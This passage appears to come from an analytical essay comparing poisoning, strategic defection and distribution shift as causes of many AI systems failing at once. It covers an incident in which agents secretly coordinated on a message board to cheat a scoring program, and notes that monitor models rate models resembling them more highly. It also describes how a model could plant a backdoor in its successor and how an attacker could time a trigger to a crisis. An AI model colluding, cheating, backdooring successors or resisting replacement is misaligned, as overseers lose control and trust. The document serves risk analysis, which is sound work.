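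They also simulated a labor market in which 20 employers each picked a language model at random to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of the applicants got no interview at all. If the employers had ranked people at random and independently, the figure would have been 0.75^20, or about 0.3%. Some of the difference comes from correct rejections, since every competent employer should reject a plainly unsuitable applicant.

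Accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so a fair measure of similarity has to subtract the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed one called CAPA, which also takes account of how confident each model is in each answer:

```
CAPA = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance)
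       / (1 − agreement expected by chance)
```

Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracy would agree. For example, if each of two models gives the correct answer an average probability of 80% on questions with four options, they would agree about 65% of the time by chance. If they actually agreed 75% of the time, their CAPA score would be about 0.28. A score of 0 means two models agree no more than independent models would.

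Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, the kind most people use. The team did not establish what causes the trend.

Both studies appeared in the first half of 2025, and developers have released much more capable models since. If the trend has continued, the mistakes of today's models are even more alike, but these results can't confirm that.

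### From exam answers to a crisis

Agreement on wrong answers is only indirect evidence that systems would fail together in a crisis. If two models were each right 80% of the time and their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on 4% of questions. With the 60% figure from Kim and colleagues, they would give the same wrong answer to about 2.4% of all questions and different wrong answers to the other 1.6%. The figure does not show whether both are wrong more than 4% of the time, which matters more to someone who needs at least one of them to work. Mistakes in the answer key could also inflate the agreement, because two models that both gave the correct answer would be counted as sharing an error.

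CAPA handles accuracy better, but it also relies on asking every model the same questions. In a crisis, systems have different jobs, tools and instructions, so a shared misconception causes a joint failure only if it matters to many of those jobs at once. Exam questions also resemble training material, whereas distribution shift concerns situations that don't, and models might agree either more or less in those situations. And an agent's work takes many steps, which gives people and other software chances to catch a mistake.

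But shared blind spots could weaken some of those checks. Developers often use one model to judge another's work, and Goel and colleagues found that models gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy. One of Alibaba's Qwen models judged a smaller Qwen to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67% of the time, although the smaller Qwen scored lower on a multiple-choice version of the test, with 41% to the Llama model's 51%. A monitoring model that resembled the agent it was watching might miss the problem that had misled the agent.

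The July incident may be better evidence for distribution shift than for strategic defection. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, and it concluded in its report that finding an unofficial message board took them outside the conditions they had trained in. Hundreds of agents also held the same false belief about the scoring program, which METR traces to their reading of the paper that introduced ExploitGym. This error affected them for days in a realistic setting. But the incident involved only two models from one developer, so it does not show that different developers' models would make the same mistake.

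### How the three causes differ

| | Poisoning | Strategic defection | Distribution shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it need an attacker? | Yes | No, but it needs AI systems with goals of their own | No |
| Who controls the timing? | The attacker, if the trigger is a date or easy to deliver | The AI systems | Nobody |
| Can it adapt to a defense? | The planted behavior can't, though a person may direct what follows | Yes | No |
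| How many developers' models would fail? | Probably one, or several if the same text passed their filters | Probably one, unless different models cooperated | Possibly all |
| Are there warning signs? | Almost none before the trigger appears | Smaller incidents, unless the systems avoid them | More errors whenever conditions are unusual |
| What is the remedy? | Block the trigger or switch to an unpoisoned model | Cut off communication and shut the systems down | Let people take over, then retrain |

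Warning signs help only if someone acts on them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes failures both to notice the signs and to respond to them. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using an earlier message board. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert, and the staff on duty advised that the test didn't need to stop. On July 4, the agents used the software service so heavily that it went down, and OpenAI resumed testing three days later. Still, people had several chances to intervene, which they would not get with a dormant backdoor. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the incident "a major warning shot" and says it might be the last.

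The remedies are also slower in practice than they appear in the table. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19, eleven days after the agents set up the main message board, and began to contain it the next day. It reported on July 23 that it had shut down all work using the research model and its close relatives, but it found another version still running and shut that down on July 29. Withdrawing a model that thousands of companies ran on their own computers would be harder than shutting down this unreleased model inside one company.

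Operators would have to identify the cause before choosing a remedy. Switching to another developer's model is a good response to poisoning but may achieve nothing if every developer's model fails under the same unfamiliar conditions. Engineers could test for a backdoor by replaying the failed request in isolation, which should reproduce the failure, and then removing the trigger, which should stop it. They could also test for distribution shift, because the error should grow as the conditions become more unusual. A strategic defector might behave well in both tests if it detected the testing.

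### Which is the likeliest

Distribution shift is probably the most likely of the three to make many systems fail at once. Circumstances change on their own, and no training set covers every situation. A poisoning attack has to meet all seven conditions in the chain, and strategic defection requires hidden goals that nobody has demonstrated in deployed systems.

Distribution shift's lead over poisoning as the likelier cause shrinks when failures are both sudden and complete. Unfamiliar conditions usually make systems less accurate without stopping them, and a crisis reaches different places at different times, so operators may be able to deal with the failures one by one. Poisoning with a date trigger could disable every affected system within a day. It may therefore account for a larger share of sudden, complete failures than of simultaneous failures in general, though perhaps still not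 most of them.

Poisoning looks likelier than strategic defection with the models in use today. Researchers have shown separately that an outsider's text can reach a training set and that a few hundred documents can plant a mild backdoor. No one has shown the equivalent for strategic defection, because the first step, a lasting goal that many copies share and conceal, is missing. This order could reverse, because strategic defection becomes more plausible as models get better at long tasks and communicate more with each other, while poisoning with a string of gibberish requires no intelligence from the model.

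The July agents went from a first message to a mass attack in under three days, although nobody had planned it. This is strong evidence that AI agents can coordinate, which supports the worry about strategic defection, but these agents coordinated to cheat at an assigned task. Unplanned coordination of this kind belongs in the comparison as a separate cause. It requires only many agents with difficult tasks and a way to communicate, without an attacker or a hidden goal, and it has already happened. It also caused the July 4 outage as a side effect, which none of the agents seems to have intended. Better containment may make it rare, but on present evidence it looks more likely than poisoning to make a large group of agents stop doing what their operators want.

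### Which would be the worst

Strategic defection would probably do the most harm. The systems could wait to defect until people depended on them most, respond to each attempt at repair and try to prevent their own replacement. They would also remain a threat after the first failure, which distinguishes Christiano's catastrophe from an outage.

A poisoned model has none of these abilities, so the danger usually ends when operators replace it, unless its payload has given a person access to the machine.

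Distribution shift is harder to rank. It involves no malice, and most systems would probably keep working, though less well. But it could affect every developer's models during an emergency, when spare capacity is lowest and the usual remedy of switching models may not work. A severe case could therefore do more damage than a poisoned model that people can replace within hours.

Deciding which cause deserves more attention requires multiplying each one's likelihood by its harm, so the least likely of the three could still matter most. For example, if strategic defection were 100 times less likely than poisoning but 1,000 times more harmful, its expected harm would be ten times as great. These numbers are invented for illustration, and nobody has good estimates.

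### Where the causes meet

An AI system with goals of its own could use poisoning as a tool. Developers already use models to label training data for other models, and Goel and colleagues expect this practice to grow because human experts are slow and expensive. A model that did this work could plant a backdoor in its successor. It would have an insider's advantage because its examples would go straight into post-training. The successor would respond to the trigger without needing to share the older model's goals or work out when to act.

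The older model would face some of the same problems as an outside attacker. It would have to choose the trigger in advance, and it might never find out whether the successor had learned it. The developer may also have a record of which model wrote which examples, and could discard all of the older model's examples if it suspected that model.

There is no public evidence that a deployed model has tried this. METR did not investigate whether the research model behind the July attack might have produced training data for other models. OpenAI stopped training and using both that model and the models derived from it, which would have been a sensible precaution whether or not it had produced such data.

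OpenAI's report does describe something similar to poisoning that happened by accident. During training, agents left notes in shared systems, sometimes just as reminders to themselves. Other agents found the notes, inferred that they were not alone and began to exchange information. Training then reinforced this behavior. The research model behind the July attack was trained while an earlier message board existed, and OpenAI thinks this probably made building another one a more obvious idea. None of the agents seems to have meant to influence a later model, so this was not data poisoning as defined here. But text that some agents wrote did change how later agents behaved, and nobody noticed in time.

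A human attacker could also exploit coordination among agents without poisoning any training data. Agents on the July board often acted on assignments from others, and for most of the period they had no reliable way to check who had sent a message. Anyone who could post there could have given orders to hundreds of agents. A backdoor would make this worse, because a single message containing the trigger would reach every agent that read the board.

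A crisis could combine poisoning with distribution shift. Suppose a backdoor disables a company's main model, and the company switches to a reserve model from another developer. The reserve has a 1% chance of failing on a normal day, but a 20% chance in a crisis unlike anything in its training. In the crisis, the same trigger is therefore 20 times as likely to leave the company with no working model. An attacker could get this effect by delivering the trigger during a war or a flood, or by choosing a trigger that such an event would produce. The crisis would also help hide the attack, because engineers who saw two different models fail on the same day would naturally blame the crisis, and might not look for a trigger until the reserve was working again and the main model was still producing nonsense.
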